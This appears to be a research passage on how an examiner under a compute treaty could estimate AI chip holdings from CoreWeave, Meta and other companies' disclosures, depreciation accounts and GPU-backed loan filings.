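Epoch AI tested its result by estimating how much the fleet should have earned. It assumed rents of $2 an hour for Hoppers and $3 for Blackwells, with customers renting 80 per cent of the available hours. This gives revenue of $4.93 billion for 2025, and CoreWeave reported $5.1 billion.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. On these assumptions, about $3.5 billion of the expected revenue comes from the 250,000 GPUs that CoreWeave was already known to have at the start of the year. Only about $1.4 billion comes from the chips added in 2025. If CoreWeave had added 20 per cent fewer chips that year, a reduction of about 50,000, the expected revenue would fall to roughly $4.6 billion, 9 per cent below the reported figure.

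An error of that size would not stand out. Applying the same method to 2024, assuming the fleet grew evenly from 53,000 to 250,000 GPUs, gives revenue of $2.1 billion. CoreWeave's actual revenue was $1.9 billion, so the estimate is about 11 per cent too high even with known chip counts.

#### The check against another data center

Epoch AI also compared CoreWeave with the Abilene site, which it estimates to have 864 H100-equivalents per megawatt. At that rate, CoreWeave's 850 MW would support 734,000 H100-equivalents, 6 per cent less than the model's figure of 781,000.

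However, Abilene uses Blackwells, while about half of CoreWeave's GPUs were Hoppers, which provide only about 680 H100-equivalents per megawatt. Applying Abilene's ratio to all of CoreWeave's capacity should therefore have overestimated the total, not underestimated it. Applying the ratio only to the 490 MW added in 2025 gives a total of about 670,000. A range of 670,000 to 780,000 H100-equivalents probably fits this evidence better than Epoch AI's interval of 758,000 to 805,000.

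Epoch AI calculates H100-equivalents from operations on 8-bit numbers where a chip supports them, according to *AI Chip Owners*, the guide to its public database. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues uses 16-bit operations. If a chip's speed relative to an H100 differs between the two types of operation, it would count for a different number of H100-equivalents in each system, so an examiner also has to convert both figures to the same basis before comparing them.

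#### Chips in storage

The estimate of 497,000 covers deployed GPUs, but an inspector would also count GPUs waiting for space. Epoch AI adds 79,000 of these and gives a total of about 520,000, although its numbers add up to about 575,000.

The mistake may be in the 79,000 figure. Epoch AI expected CoreWeave to add 145 to 200 MW in the first quarter of 2026 and meant to count only the 40 per cent that would come online within five weeks. But 79,000 is roughly the number of Blackwells needed to fill the whole quarter's capacity. Forty per cent of that is about 32,000, which would bring the total to 529,000, within Epoch AI's interval of 507,000 to 534,000. This explanation is only a guess, so the deployed figure is safer to use.

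### Running the calculation backwards

CoreWeave reports its servers and related hardware as technology equipment, which had a gross cost of $1.30 billion at the end of 2023 and $9.15 billion a year later. The table below divides those amounts by $45,000, the middle of the range used for Meta, on the assumption that all of the equipment is AI equipment. The last column instead divides the reported power by 1,454 watts, which Epoch AI derived from server specifications rather than from CoreWeave's own count.

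| | Disclosed GPUs | Estimate from cost | Estimate from power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fleet at end of 2023 | 53,000 | 29,000 (−46%) | 48,000 (−9%) |
| Added during 2024 | 197,000 | 174,000 (−11%) | 199,000 (+1%) |
| Fleet at end of 2024 | 250,000 | 203,000 (−19%) | 248,000 (−1%) |

The estimate from cost is too low every time. At $40,000 to $50,000 per chip, it gives 183,000 to 229,000 GPUs at the end of 2024, and even the top of that range is more than 20,000 below CoreWeave's published count. An examiner who knew nothing about CoreWeave's business and assumed, as for Meta, that accelerators made up 50 to 90 per cent of the spending would have estimated 91,000 to 206,000.

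For a treaty, an underestimate is more dangerous than an overestimate. If CoreWeave had declared 200,000 GPUs and hidden the other 50,000, the examiner's estimate of 203,000 would have appeared to confirm the declaration.

#### Where the error comes from

CoreWeave's technology equipment cost less than the calculation assumed, an average of $36,600 for each GPU it was running at the end of 2024. The $45,000 figure comes from the price of Blackwell racks, while CoreWeave's fleet was mostly Hoppers, with some older, cheaper chips. The average for the GPUs it added in 2024 was $39,800, just under the bottom of the assumed range.

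The 2023 figure of only $24,500 of technology equipment per GPU on CoreWeave's books is harder to explain. Epoch AI believes that about 44,200 of the 53,000 GPUs were H100s. Even if the others had cost nothing, each H100 would have cost $29,400, a quarter less than the chips added the following year.

One possible reason is that CoreWeave had already switched on some GPUs that its accountants had not yet moved from construction in progress to equipment. The count would then include GPUs that were missing from the equipment line. Moving $500 million from construction in progress to equipment at the end of 2023 would raise that year's average to $34,000 and lower the 2024 average to $37,000, making the two much more consistent.

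Retirements explain almost none of the error. CoreWeave had $117 million of accumulated depreciation at the start of 2024 and charged another $861 million during the year. The year-end balance was $965 million, so the assets removed from the books had only about $13 million of accumulated depreciation. This means CoreWeave retired very little, unless it disposed of a lot of nearly new equipment, which is unlikely for a company growing this fast.

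The published count also has a gap, because it leaves out GPUs that CoreWeave had bought but not yet installed. At the end of 2023 CoreWeave had $2.26 billion of construction in progress, more than the cost of all the technology equipment it had in service. According to the prospectus, CoreWeave usually installs a system three months after buying it. If all of this money had gone on GPU systems at about $40,000 per chip, CoreWeave would have had another 56,000 GPUs, and an inspector could have found twice the number in the prospectus. By the end of 2024 the $3.2 billion under construction could have paid for up to 80,000 GPUs beyond the published count, although some of it was probably for fitting out data centers.

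Outside cost estimates would not necessarily have helped. The Next Platform's *CoreWeave’s 250,000-Strong GPU Fleet Undercuts The Big Clouds* valued the GPUs at around $7.5 billion and the systems built from them at about $15 billion, or $60,000 per GPU. Dividing CoreWeave's booked cost by $60,000 gives 152,000 GPUs, which is 39 per cent too low.

#### CoreWeave's own cost per GPU

CoreWeave calculates the cost per GPU that an examiner needs when it works out how quickly it recovers its investment. It takes the growth in its property and equipment each quarter, excluding the change in construction in progress, and divides it by the number of GPUs that went into service. For all of 2024, this gives $8.3 billion divided by 197,000, or $42,300 per GPU. This is higher than $39,800 because it includes software and data-center fittings.

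An examiner could get close to this number without knowing the chip count. CoreWeave expects to earn back its investment, minus customers' advance payments, in about 2.5 years. At $2 an hour, a GPU under contract brings in about $17,500 a year. CoreWeave's operating profit before depreciation and certain other items was 64 per cent of revenue in 2024, so 2.5 years would return about $28,000 per GPU. Customers paid 15 to 25 per cent of the contract value in advance, which adds $10,500 to $17,500 per GPU on an average four-year contract. The original investment would have been $38,500 to $45,500 per GPU.

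That range includes the true figure but depends on the assumed rent. Other companies that publish payback periods may define them differently. Still, a company that refuses to disclose its GPU count may be willing to tell investors the payback period for each GPU.

The estimate from power did much better, missing the 2024 total by only 1 per cent. It works only if the company reports power for computers separately from power for cooling, and if the chip type is known. Using the wrong type can cause a large error. At the end of 2022, when the fleet was a mixture of older cards, assuming 1,454 watts per GPU would have given 6,900 GPUs instead of 17,000. An examiner with access to both power and cost records should probably start with power and use cost to look for chips that have not been plugged in.

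### What other companies disclose

Few other companies have published anything as direct. Tesla told investors in a 2025 presentation that it had 120,000 H100-equivalents of training capacity at the end of September that year. According to Epoch AI, Tesla did not explain how it converted its chips into this unit, so the figure could mean 120,000 H100s or about 48,000 Blackwells. The figure also covers only training. Epoch AI thinks this leaves out little, because Tesla does most of its inference on custom hardware inside its cars.

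For xAI, now part of SpaceX, Epoch AI starts from the capacity of the company's two data centers near Memphis and uses company statements about which chips they contain. This method tends to undercount xAI's chips because they arrive before a site begins operating. Epoch AI made an exception for B200s delivered in autumn 2025, counting them from shortly before their estimated online date. The estimate also leaves out a reported site in Atlanta with about 12,000 GPUs.

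Outside investors own part of one of the Memphis sites, but Epoch AI assigns all the chips there to xAI. Epoch AI calls its ownership categories informal and advises against using them to judge a company's assets in financial terms. An examiner who found fewer chips in xAI's accounts than in Epoch AI's database would therefore have to check the investors' books before suspecting that any were missing.

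A supplier may disclose orders that its customer does not. Broadcom said that Anthropic had ordered $21 billion worth of Google's latest TPUs, and its chief executive spoke of 1 GW of TPU computing for Anthropic in 2026. Assuming 1,700 watts per chip, Epoch AI converts the 1 GW into roughly 600,000 TPUs, or about 1.4 million H100-equivalents. These figures are orders and targets, so an examiner can use them to estimate Anthropic's future stock but not to count the chips it already has.

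| Company | Published figure | What it counts | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | More than 250,000 GPUs | All GPUs running at the end of 2024 | Prospectus, outside the audited statements |
| Tesla | 120,000 H100-equivalents | Training capacity in September 2025; conversion not explained | Investor presentation |
| Meta | 600,000 H100-equivalents | Planned total for the end of 2024 | Company statement |
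| Anthropic | 1 GW of TPUs | Planned deliveries in 2026 | Supplier's earnings call |

Where a company publishes only its revenue, the rental prices above can be used to convert it into a rough chip count. Each $1 billion of annual revenue from renting GPUs corresponds to about 71,000 Hoppers at $2 an hour, or 48,000 Blackwells at $3. Epoch AI uses revenue to compare CoreWeave with two other GPU cloud companies, Lambda and Nebius, and describes each one's revenue as a relatively small fraction of CoreWeave's. The conversion works only for companies that rent out nearly all their chips, because it would miss any they keep for their own use.

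### Whether an auditor has checked the count

Deloitte's audit opinion in CoreWeave's prospectus covers the financial statements and their notes. One of those notes gives the $9.15 billion of technology equipment that the estimate starts from, so Deloitte had to consider whether that figure was materially correct. The GPU count used to test the estimate is unaudited, because the 250,000 GPUs and 360 MW appear in the parts of the prospectus that describe the business, which are outside the opinion.

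Deloitte's audit also did not fully check how CoreWeave keeps its records. It did not cover the company's internal controls over financial reporting, in which CoreWeave disclosed material weaknesses. The previous auditor had identified a shortage of qualified staff in accounting, finance and operations. A company's accounts can be accurate in total even if its list of individual machines is poor.

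There is still some reason to trust the count, because US law allows investors to sue over material misstatements in a prospectus, even unaudited ones. A company selling shares is also more likely to exaggerate its fleet than to hide part of it, while a company declaring chips under a treaty might do the opposite. Counts published before an agreement exists are therefore useful for checking later declarations. If CoreWeave later declared fewer than 250,000 GPUs, an examiner could ask for sale or scrapping records to account for the difference.

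## Depreciation and the dispute over how long accelerators last

When a company's accounts do not give the gross cost of its servers, an examiner can sometimes work it out from the depreciation and the number of years over which the company spreads the cost. Since late 2025, investors have argued about whether those periods are realistic. The answer could change the largest holders' reported profits by tens of billions of dollars a year, but it matters much less for the number of chips in their data centers.

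### Booked, economic and physical life

Large cloud companies generally use straight-line depreciation for servers, which charges the same amount every year:

annual depreciation = (cost − residual value) ÷ booked life

Residual value is what the company expects to get for a machine after it stops using it. Straight-line depreciation is conventional but not legally required. According to National Law Review's *The Useful Lives of GPUs* (2025), US rules allow any systematic and rational method, including one that charges more in the early years. Depreciation starts only when the asset enters service, so chips still recorded as construction in progress add nothing to the depreciation figure.

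The booked life is the company's estimate of how long it will use the asset. The economic life is how long the asset is worth running, and the physical life is how long it works. These can be very different. Shaffer (2026), in *The AI Chip Depreciation Debate*, a case for business students, asks whether a chip that functions for a decade could be economically obsolete in two years. A company might depreciate the same chip over six years.

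For a treaty, how long accelerators physically last matters most. A government that wants to train a forbidden model does not need to make a profit, so it could keep using accelerators that no cloud company would pay to power.

### Working backwards from depreciation

An examiner can draw two inferences from a company's depreciation:

gross cost ≈ annual depreciation × booked life

average age ≈ accumulated depreciation ÷ gross cost × booked life

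The first formula reverses the straight-line calculation, assuming no residual value. The second works because a machine two years into a six-year life has been depreciated by a third of its cost. If accumulated depreciation is a third of gross cost across the fleet, the average machine is about two years old.

Suppose a company reports $10 billion of depreciation a year, all of it on AI servers with an installed cost of $40,000 per accelerator.

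| Booked life | Implied gross cost | Implied accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| 6 years | $60 billion | 1.5 million |
| 5 years | $50 billion | 1.25 million |
| 4 years | $40 billion | 1 million |
| 3 years | $30 billion | 750,000 |

The examiner has to use the useful life in the company's accounts, even if it seems unrealistic. Suppose a company with 1.5 million accelerators depreciates its servers over six years. An examiner who puts three years in the formula because it seems more realistic will miss half of the accelerators.

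Residual value can cause an error of similar size. Suppose the company plans to sell its servers after three years for 45 per cent of what it paid. Three years of depreciation at $10 billion a year then covers only 55 per cent of the cost, so the gross cost is $30 billion ÷ 0.55, or about $55 billion. That is almost 1.4 million accelerators instead of 750,000. An examiner who finds an unusually short booked life should therefore ask about the residual value before using the table.

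### Testing the formulas on CoreWeave and Meta

CoreWeave's accounts can be used to test both formulas. The company charged $861 million of depreciation in 2024, and SiliconANGLE's *Resetting GPU depreciation* (2025) lists its depreciation period as six years. Multiplying the two gives $5.2 billion of equipment, but CoreWeave had $9.15 billion of technology equipment at the end of the year. Even using the company's true average of $36,600 per GPU, the estimate would be 141,000 GPUs, when CoreWeave was running 250,000.

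Fast growth explains the error. CoreWeave started the year with $1.30 billion of technology equipment, and a server that enters service at the start of October adds just three months of depreciation to that year's accounts. The formula therefore gives roughly the average for the year. The midpoint between $1.30 billion and $9.15 billion is $5.2 billion, the same as the estimate. When equipment grows steadily through the year, the formula misses about half of the growth.

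The same thing will happen with the much larger purchases of 2026. Mint's *Big Tech’s spending spree is about far more than capex* estimates that Alphabet's planned 2026 spending includes about $108 billion of servers, or $18 billion a year of depreciation over six years. If those servers enter service evenly during the year, the 2026 accounts will include only about $9 billion of that depreciation, and multiplying the $9 billion by six would leave out $54 billion of servers.

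The age formula works better. CoreWeave had $965 million of accumulated depreciation at the end of 2024, which gives an average age of 0.63 years, or between seven and eight months. That fits a company that installed most of its fleet during the year. The examiner can also infer that the typical machine entered service around May 2024, when nearly all the GPUs Nvidia sold were Hoppers, so a Hopper price is the right one. A fleet with the same average age could still contain some much older cards.

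Meta is a harder test because its servers vary more in age. Its depreciation on servers and network assets was $11.34 billion in 2024, according to the annual filing quoted in Clapham's *Amazon’s AI Reality Check* (2025). Before 2025, Meta booked lives of four to five years, according to a *Wall Street Journal* article summarised in Slashdot's *The Accounting Uproar Over How Fast an AI Chip Depreciates* (2025). At five years, the formula gives $56.7 billion, 17 per cent below the actual $68.4 billion.

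An examiner can correct for much of the growth by using the latest quarter. Meta (2025) reported total depreciation and amortization of $4.46 billion for the last quarter of 2024, an annual rate of $17.8 billion, compared with $15.5 billion for the full year. If server depreciation followed the same pattern, its annual rate was about $13.1 billion by the end of 2024. Multiplying that by five gives $65 billion, which is only 5 per cent too low.

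#### Machines that have outlived their booked life

Part of the remaining gap probably comes from servers that Meta had already fully depreciated. These servers stay in gross cost until the company removes them, but they add nothing to annual depreciation. Clapham divides Meta's average gross cost for 2024 by the year's depreciation and gets 5.1 years. Because this is slightly longer than the lives Meta was using, he concludes that some of the servers were fully depreciated.

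If a company has bought 250,000 accelerators for $10 billion at the start of each of the past eight years, depreciates them over six years and still runs them all, it has two million accelerators with a gross cost of $80 billion. Only the last six purchases still produce depreciation, so the annual charge is $10 billion and the first formula gives 1.5 million accelerators. The second formula gives an average age of 4.1 years at the end of the eighth year instead of the true 4.5, because a machine's accumulated depreciation stops growing after six years.

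This will matter more as AI fleets age. Feeley (2026), in *Millions Watched Zuckerberg Sip A Guinness. Nobody Heard What He Said Next*, reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, expects the company to keep using its GPUs for some time after they are fully depreciated. An examiner who relied on annual depreciation would then stop counting Meta's older accelerators while they were still running.

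#### Depreciation that mixes servers with other assets

Many companies do not publish depreciation for servers alone. If Meta had published only its total depreciation for 2024, the formula with a five-year life would have given $77 billion, 13 per cent more than its servers and network assets cost. That estimate would have looked reasonable only because two errors partly offset each other. Growth would have lowered it, and including depreciation on buildings and other assets would have raised it by more.

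Amazon's accounts are harder to interpret because its equipment includes trucks, aircraft and warehouse robots. Clapham tried and failed to reconcile its server depreciation with the rest of its accounts, and doubted that more work would have solved the problem. He finds it easier to estimate the age of assets at companies that use international accounting standards, since they publish more detail for each class of asset.

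New US rules will help only a little. According to Mint's *Big Tech accounting creates a blind spot in the AI boom*, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle do not list depreciation on their income statements. A standard approved in 2024 will make companies split their expenses into five categories, including depreciation, but it takes effect for most of them only in 2028. The depreciation category would still combine servers with buildings.

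### How server lives have changed since 2020

The large holders have all lengthened the booked lives of their servers, some of them more than once.

| Company | Earlier booked life | Booked life in late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | As little as 3 years in 2020; 4 to 5 before 2025 | 5.5 years for most servers |
| Alphabet | 3 years in 2020 | 6 years |
| Microsoft | 3 years in 2020 | 6 years |
| Amazon | 3 years until January 2020; 6 in 2024 | 6 years, but 5 for some servers |
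| Oracle | 4 years until fiscal 2022; 5 until fiscal 2024 | 6 years |
| CoreWeave | – | 6 years |

Oracle's figures come from the filings that Clapham quotes, and the others come mostly from Slashdot and SiliconANGLE. According to SiliconANGLE, Lambda uses a five-year life and Nebius a four-year life, both shorter than CoreWeave's.

In January 2025, two of the largest companies, Meta and Amazon, changed their estimates of server life in opposite directions. Meta extended the life of most of its servers to 5.5 years and expected this to reduce its 2025 depreciation by about $2.9 billion. Amazon cut the life of some servers and network equipment from six years to five, citing the faster pace of technology development, "particularly in the area of artificial intelligence and machine learning". It expected the shorter lives of equipment it already had to reduce its 2025 operating income by about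 $0.7 billion. Microsoft's extension in July 2026 applied to buildings, not servers.

### Burry's claim and the replies

Michael Burry, the investor who predicted the 2008 US housing collapse, attacked these longer lives in November 2025. He called the practice "one of the more common frauds of the modern era" and estimated that large technology companies would understate their depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Roytburg (2025), in *The ‘Big Short’ investor betting $1 billion against the AI bubble*, reports Burry's estimates that the understatement would inflate profits by 26.9 per cent at Oracle and 20.8 per cent at Meta.

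The claim rests on how quickly Nvidia releases new chips, which is now every 12 to 18 months. Burry believes the hardware has a real economic life of only two to three years. Richard Jarc, an analyst quoted by Roytburg, puts it at one or two years. Roytburg also cites an estimate by *The Economist* that depreciating the servers of five large companies over three years would cut their combined pre-tax profits by $26 billion a year, or about 8 per cent.

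Nvidia replied that its customers depreciate their hardware over four to six years, based on how long they have kept it in use. SiliconANGLE describes how a GPU could stay useful for six years, spending the first two training the most advanced models, the next two answering users' requests in real time, and the last two on work that can wait, such as processing large batches of data. It still expects the large cloud companies to settle on about five years, because newer chips do more work for the same power.

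Cooper (2026), in *Hyperscaler depreciation*, rejects the charge of fraud on accounting grounds. The booked life is supposed to be how long a particular company expects to use the asset, so two companies can honestly choose different lives for the same server. A company that sells its servers early should also allow for the resale price. The annual charge is 18.3 per cent of the cost with a three-year life and a residual value of 45 per cent, and 18.2 per cent with a 5.5-year life and no residual value.

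Cooper adds that a company that chooses too long a life will eventually have to explain a loss or a higher charge. Amazon recorded about $920 million of accelerated depreciation and related charges in the last quarter of 2024, when it decided to retire some equipment early. Cooper's argument is a fair answer to the accusation of fraud, but it doesn't show that six years is right for AI servers. Few of the accelerators that companies bought during the AI boom have reached that age.

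### Rents and resale prices in 2026

Prices for older GPUs have so far contradicted predictions of a very short economic life. Nvidia has brought out two newer generations since the H100 became available in 2022, yet the cost of renting an H100 had risen 45 per cent since December 2025, according to figures from the investment firm Social Capital in International Business Times UK's *'Freefall': Ken Griffin's GPU Warning Gets Blunt Backing From Michael Burry*. Duprey (2026), in *Michael Burry Warned AI Chips Would Lose Value Fast*, reports a similar finding from Silicon Data, a company that tracks GPU prices, whose chief executive said in November that rents for some older chips were rising.

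Resale evidence is thinner and less favourable. In late 2025, the National Law Review cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that H100 systems sold for less than half the price of new ones by their third year. A reader's comment on Slashdot quotes the article as giving an average of around 45 per cent of the new price, based on Silicon Data's figures. Zuckerberg said in October 2026 that an H100 was worth more than it had been a year earlier, but he runs one of the largest H100 fleets and has an interest in that being true.

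The high rents may not last. Ken Griffin, founder of the investment firm Citadel, warned that GPU rents would go into "freefall" if supply exceeded demand, as telecommunications prices did after companies laid too much optical fibre around 2000. Burry agreed. Duprey also notes that Nvidia's next generation of chips, Vera Rubin, could ease the shortage that keeps older chips in demand.

Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, points out that a company's accounting can be wrong even if its old chips still work. A company could keep old accelerators running profitably and still have recorded too little depreciation on them in the early years. Hourly rental prices are also only indirect evidence of a chip's resale value. He considers the market for used AI chips too thin for its prices to show whether the depreciation is right, especially for a company like Meta that never sells its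 chips.

Regulators have not resolved the question either. In November 2026, International Business Times UK's *'I Tried to Warn You All'* mentioned a report that the US Securities and Exchange Commission was examining possible accounting issues at Nvidia. Burry's $176 billion figure, however, concerns the companies that buy Nvidia's chips.

### What the dispute changes in a chip count

Even if Burry is right about the whole $176 billion, the companies still own the same accelerators. In Rajgopal's example, a $40,000 chip has a net book value after two years of $20,000 with a four-year life or $30,000 with an eight-year life, but its gross cost is $40,000 in both cases. An examiner who counts accelerators from gross cost, as in the estimate for Meta's servers, can therefore ignore the dispute.

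An examiner who estimates a chip stock from annual depreciation can mistake a change in booked life for a change in the fleet. Meta's change in January 2025 reduced its annual depreciation by $2.9 billion, which equals a year's depreciation on $14.5 billion of servers with a five-year life. If all of those servers had been AI servers at $40,000 per accelerator, the change would have looked like a loss of about 360,000 accelerators.

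Using the new life in the formula only partly solves this. When a company changes an asset's booked life, it leaves past depreciation alone and spreads the remaining book value over the remaining years. Suppose it bought a server for $300,000 two years ago and booked a four-year life, leaving $150,000 of book value. If it extends the life to 5.5 years, it charges that $150,000 over the next 3.5 years, or about $43,000 a year. Multiplying the annual charge by 5.5 gives a cost of $236,000, 21 per cent too low. The error disappears only when the company has replaced the servers it owned before the change.

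Clapham could not see how Meta saved $2.9 billion by adding six months to its server lives when Amazon, with far more equipment, lost only about $1 billion a year by removing twelve months. The explanation may be that some of Meta's servers probably had four-year lives, so they gained 18 months instead of six. For the server in the example, that change cuts the annual charge by 43 per cent. Amazon also changed the life of only some of its servers.

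Amazon's disclosure allows a rough estimate of how much equipment was affected. Cutting the life of a new $300,000 server from six years to five raises the annual charge by $10,000, or 3.3 per cent of its cost. If the server is already two years old, the increase is about $16,700, or 5.6 per cent. An extra charge of $0.7 billion in 2025 therefore implies that the affected equipment originally cost between $13 billion and $21 billion, if it was up to two years old on average. Amazon's property note contains no comparable figure for servers. Amazon did not say whether these were its AI servers, so an examiner could use the estimate only as a reason to ask the company.

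### Retirement and resale

A country's stock of AI chips falls only when chips are destroyed or leave the country. An accelerator's economic life matters to an examiner because it affects when companies take machines out of service, and few accounts show those retirements directly.

A company that buys 250,000 accelerators every year holds 750,000 if it disposes of them after three years and 1.5 million if it keeps them for six. The purchase records are identical in both cases, so an examiner who had only those records could not tell whether a declaration of 750,000 was honest.

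The difference is much smaller when purchases are growing fast. Suppose the company doubles its purchases every year and bought one million accelerators in the latest year. Keeping them for three years gives a stock of 1.75 million, and keeping them for six gives 1.97 million. Three-year retirement reduces the count by only 11 per cent, and the reduction in H100-equivalents would be smaller still, because the oldest chips are usually the slowest. At recent growth rates, uncertainty about retirement is therefore less serious than uncertainty about the share of server spending that goes on accelerators, though uncertainty about retirement will become more serious if growth slows.

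An examiner can estimate total retirements from accumulated depreciation:

depreciation on retired assets = opening accumulated depreciation + depreciation for the year − closing accumulated depreciation

Meta's accumulated depreciation rose by $14 billion during 2025, from $43.3 billion to $57.3 billion. Slashdot puts Meta's depreciation for the first nine months at almost $13 billion, or about $17.3 billion for a full year at the same rate. The difference, roughly $3.3 billion, is depreciation on assets that Meta removed from its books. This agrees fairly well with the estimate of about $3 billion from gross cost and capital expenditure, although Meta's depreciation was probably higher in the last quarter, which would raise the $3.3 billion figure. Neither method separates servers from other assets, let alone accelerators from ordinary servers.

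Profits are even less informative, because a company's profit does not change when it scraps a fully depreciated server. The company removes the same amount from gross cost and accumulated depreciation. Cooper's point that mistakes eventually appear as losses therefore applies only to machines that a company retires before they are fully depreciated.

Even then, a reader cannot work out the number of machines from the loss. Amazon expected $0.6 billion of accelerated depreciation in 2025 on top of the $920 million, for a total of about $1.5 billion. If this was the equipment's remaining book value, its original cost was about $3 billion if Amazon had depreciated half of it, or about $9 billion if Amazon had depreciated five-sixths. In its statement, Amazon did not say how old the equipment was or what happened to it afterwards.

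What happened to the servers afterwards matters more for a treaty. A server that leaves Amazon's books might go to a scrapyard, a smaller company in the same country or a buyer abroad. An examiner who subtracts every retired accelerator from the national total will undercount if some were sold domestically. It would be safer to keep each one in the total until the holder shows that it was destroyed or exported.

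A fall in GPU prices would make this harder. Sixteen new H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so a used set at 45 per cent of that price would cost about $225,000. If Griffin's glut arrives, large holders may sell older accelerators in bulk, and many of the buyers could be private companies that publish no accounts. The current shortage has the opposite effect because it gives holders good reason to keep their chips, although it also gives them a reason to replace old chips with more efficient ones in buildings that have no spare power.

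Rajgopal wants Meta to publish a table of its chip fleet that investors could audit. If the table included retirements and sales, it would also fill most of this gap for an examiner. For now, the best outside evidence may come from lenders. *The Second Contract* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) finds that the credit agreements of CoreWeave and two other data-center companies, IREN and Nscale, do not let them sell GPU servers in the ordinary course of business. Accelerators under such agreements are less likely to have been sold while the loan is outstanding.

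## Loans secured on accelerators and what their filings reveal

Lenders can lose money if the accelerators pledged to them are missing or already pledged to someone else, so they have a reason to check. However, they publish very little of what they find.

CoreWeave's loans are the best place to start because the company has filed several of the contracts with the US securities regulator.

### How a chip-backed loan works

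CoreWeave's *Credit Agreement* (2026), signed on 15 May 2026, covers a loan of up to $3.1 billion. The borrower is CoreWeave Financing DDTL V, LLC, a special-purpose company that CoreWeave set up in Delaware. A special-purpose company is a separate legal entity that owns particular assets and borrows against them. DDTL stands for delayed draw term loan, in which lenders promise a maximum amount at the start and the borrower takes the money in stages.

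The special-purpose company has two contracts to supply customers with computing power, one of which CoreWeave signed and then transferred to it. To fulfill them, it buys GPU servers from suppliers or from CoreWeave. Any used servers it buys from CoreWeave must have been in service for no more than six months, and it pays their cost minus depreciation.

Until 30 September 2026, CoreWeave's special-purpose company could borrow 71.42 per cent of its eligible spending, plus fees. For every $5 from the lenders, CoreWeave had to find $2 elsewhere. The special-purpose company pledged nearly everything it owned, including the servers, the customer contracts and its bank accounts, and CoreWeave guaranteed the debt.

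Unless the lenders waive the conditions, they release money for servers only when the borrower has title to them, the servers have arrived at or near the data center, and the halls where they will go have power. Money drawn under this loan is therefore evidence of delivered chips, unlike a supplier's order book, which only shows planned ones. The lenders' records should also include chips in a nearby warehouse, which CoreWeave's published GPU counts leave out.

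If the special-purpose company borrowed the full $3.1 billion, its eligible spending was about $4.3 billion. At an installed cost of $40,000 to $50,000 each, that would pay for 87,000 to 109,000 accelerators. The true number could be lower, since component prices rose in 2026 and some of the loan goes to fees.

Under one clause, if CoreWeave has arranged a tax exemption, the other party to the arrangement may hold title to the servers. In the United States, that party is typically a local development agency. CoreWeave would still possess the chips and have to declare them, but an examiner who searched by legal owner might not find them listed as CoreWeave's property.

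### From $2.3 billion to $8.5 billion

CoreWeave has repeated this structure for several loans, each with a new special-purpose company. The table shows the most it could borrow under each loan.

| Date | Maximum | Borrower | Customers | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | $2.3 billion | CoreWeave Compute Acquisition Co. II | Not named | About 15% |
| May 2024 | $7.6 billion | CoreWeave Compute Acquisition Co. IV | Not named | About 11% |
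| July 2025 | $2.6 billion | CoreWeave Compute Acquisition Co. VII | OpenAI | Benchmark + 4 points |
| March 2026 | $8.5 billion | – | Meta, according to press reports | Benchmark + 2.25 points, or about 5.9% fixed |
| May 2026 | $3.1 billion | CoreWeave Financing DDTL V | Two, not named | Benchmark + 4.5 points |
| August 2026 | $2.6 billion | – | Anthropic and two trading firms, according to press reports | – |

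The researcher Glenn Lockwood, who compiled a table of CoreWeave's debts from its prospectus, estimated the interest rates for the first two loans. The investment firms Magnetar and Blackstone led the 2023 loan (CoreWeave, 2023). Reuters' *CoreWeave raises $2.3 billion in debt collateralized by Nvidia chips* called the use of H100s as collateral unusual. Nine months later, CoreWeave (2024) announced another loan, this one for $7.5 billion, which it later reported in its accounts as up to $7.6 billion.

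By March 2026 lenders were treating these loans more like loans to a power plant with a long-term buyer for its electricity. The credit-rating agency Moody's rated CoreWeave's $8.5 billion loan A3, well inside the range that cautious investors such as insurers can buy. The law firm Latham & Watkins (2026) called it the first GPU-backed financing to receive an investment-grade rating. According to Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Raises $8.5 Billion GPU Loan Backed by Meta Deal* (2026), the Meta contracts backing the loan were worth at least $19 billion, more than twice the amount borrowed.

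The $3.1 billion loan two months later was the first of its kind that CoreWeave's banks sold to a broad group of investors. CoreWeave announced that Moody's rated it Ba2, which is below investment grade. Its interest margin was twice that of the March loan. Both loans paid for GPU servers, so the difference in margin is probably due more to the customers than to the chips.

Lenders had considered customers' credit ratings from the beginning. CoreWeave's *Parent Guarantee and Pledge Agreement* (2023), which supported the first loan, includes a test of the company's contracted revenue. Revenue from customers with an investment-grade rating counts in full, while revenue from other customers is multiplied by a factor that CoreWeave has blacked out but is presumably less than one.

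This makes the size of a loan a weaker guide to the number of chips behind it. The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Lands $8.5 Billion GPU-Backed Financing in Latest AI Deal* (2026) reported that CoreWeave could initially borrow about $7.5 billion of the March loan, and the other $1 billion as the assets "reach stabilization". The extra borrowing therefore seems to depend on how well the assets perform, and CoreWeave may not have to buy more chips to get it. An examiner who converted that $1 billion into chips, using the ratio in the May agreement and a price of $45,000 per chip, would add 31,000 accelerators that might not exist.

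A lender that relies on Meta to pay also has less reason to worry about individual servers. If 50 of them were missing but Meta still paid its bills, the lender would get its money back.

The August 2026 loan moved some of the risk back to the hardware. The debt lasts about five years, but the customer contracts average about three, so the lenders depend on CoreWeave finding new work for the chips. Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises CoreWeave on $2.6 Billion Loan Facility* (2026) attributes this to lenders' confidence in long-term demand for GPUs, though Kirkland was acting for CoreWeave. The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Closes $2.6 Billion AI Loan at Wider Spread* (2026) reported that the company could renew the contracts or assign the capacity to other customers. These lenders have more reason to care how long the accelerators keep earning money and whether all of them are present.

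### The public notice

A chip-backed loan in the United States can leave three kinds of record: a short public notice, the contract between lender and borrower, and the lender's own files on the equipment. The notice is the easiest to find but contains the least information.

A lender whose loan is secured on accelerators files a financing statement so that its claim will take priority over most later ones. Article 9 of the Uniform Commercial Code, the model law that US states have adopted for loans secured on movable property, sets the statement's form. Under section 9-502, the statement must give the names of the debtor and the lender or its representative, and indicate the collateral. It does not have to give the loan amount, the number of machines or their location.

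Section 9-504 allows the lender to describe the collateral in its filing as "all assets". Section 9-108 does not allow that description in the contract between the parties, but the contract can still name a category such as equipment without listing any machines.

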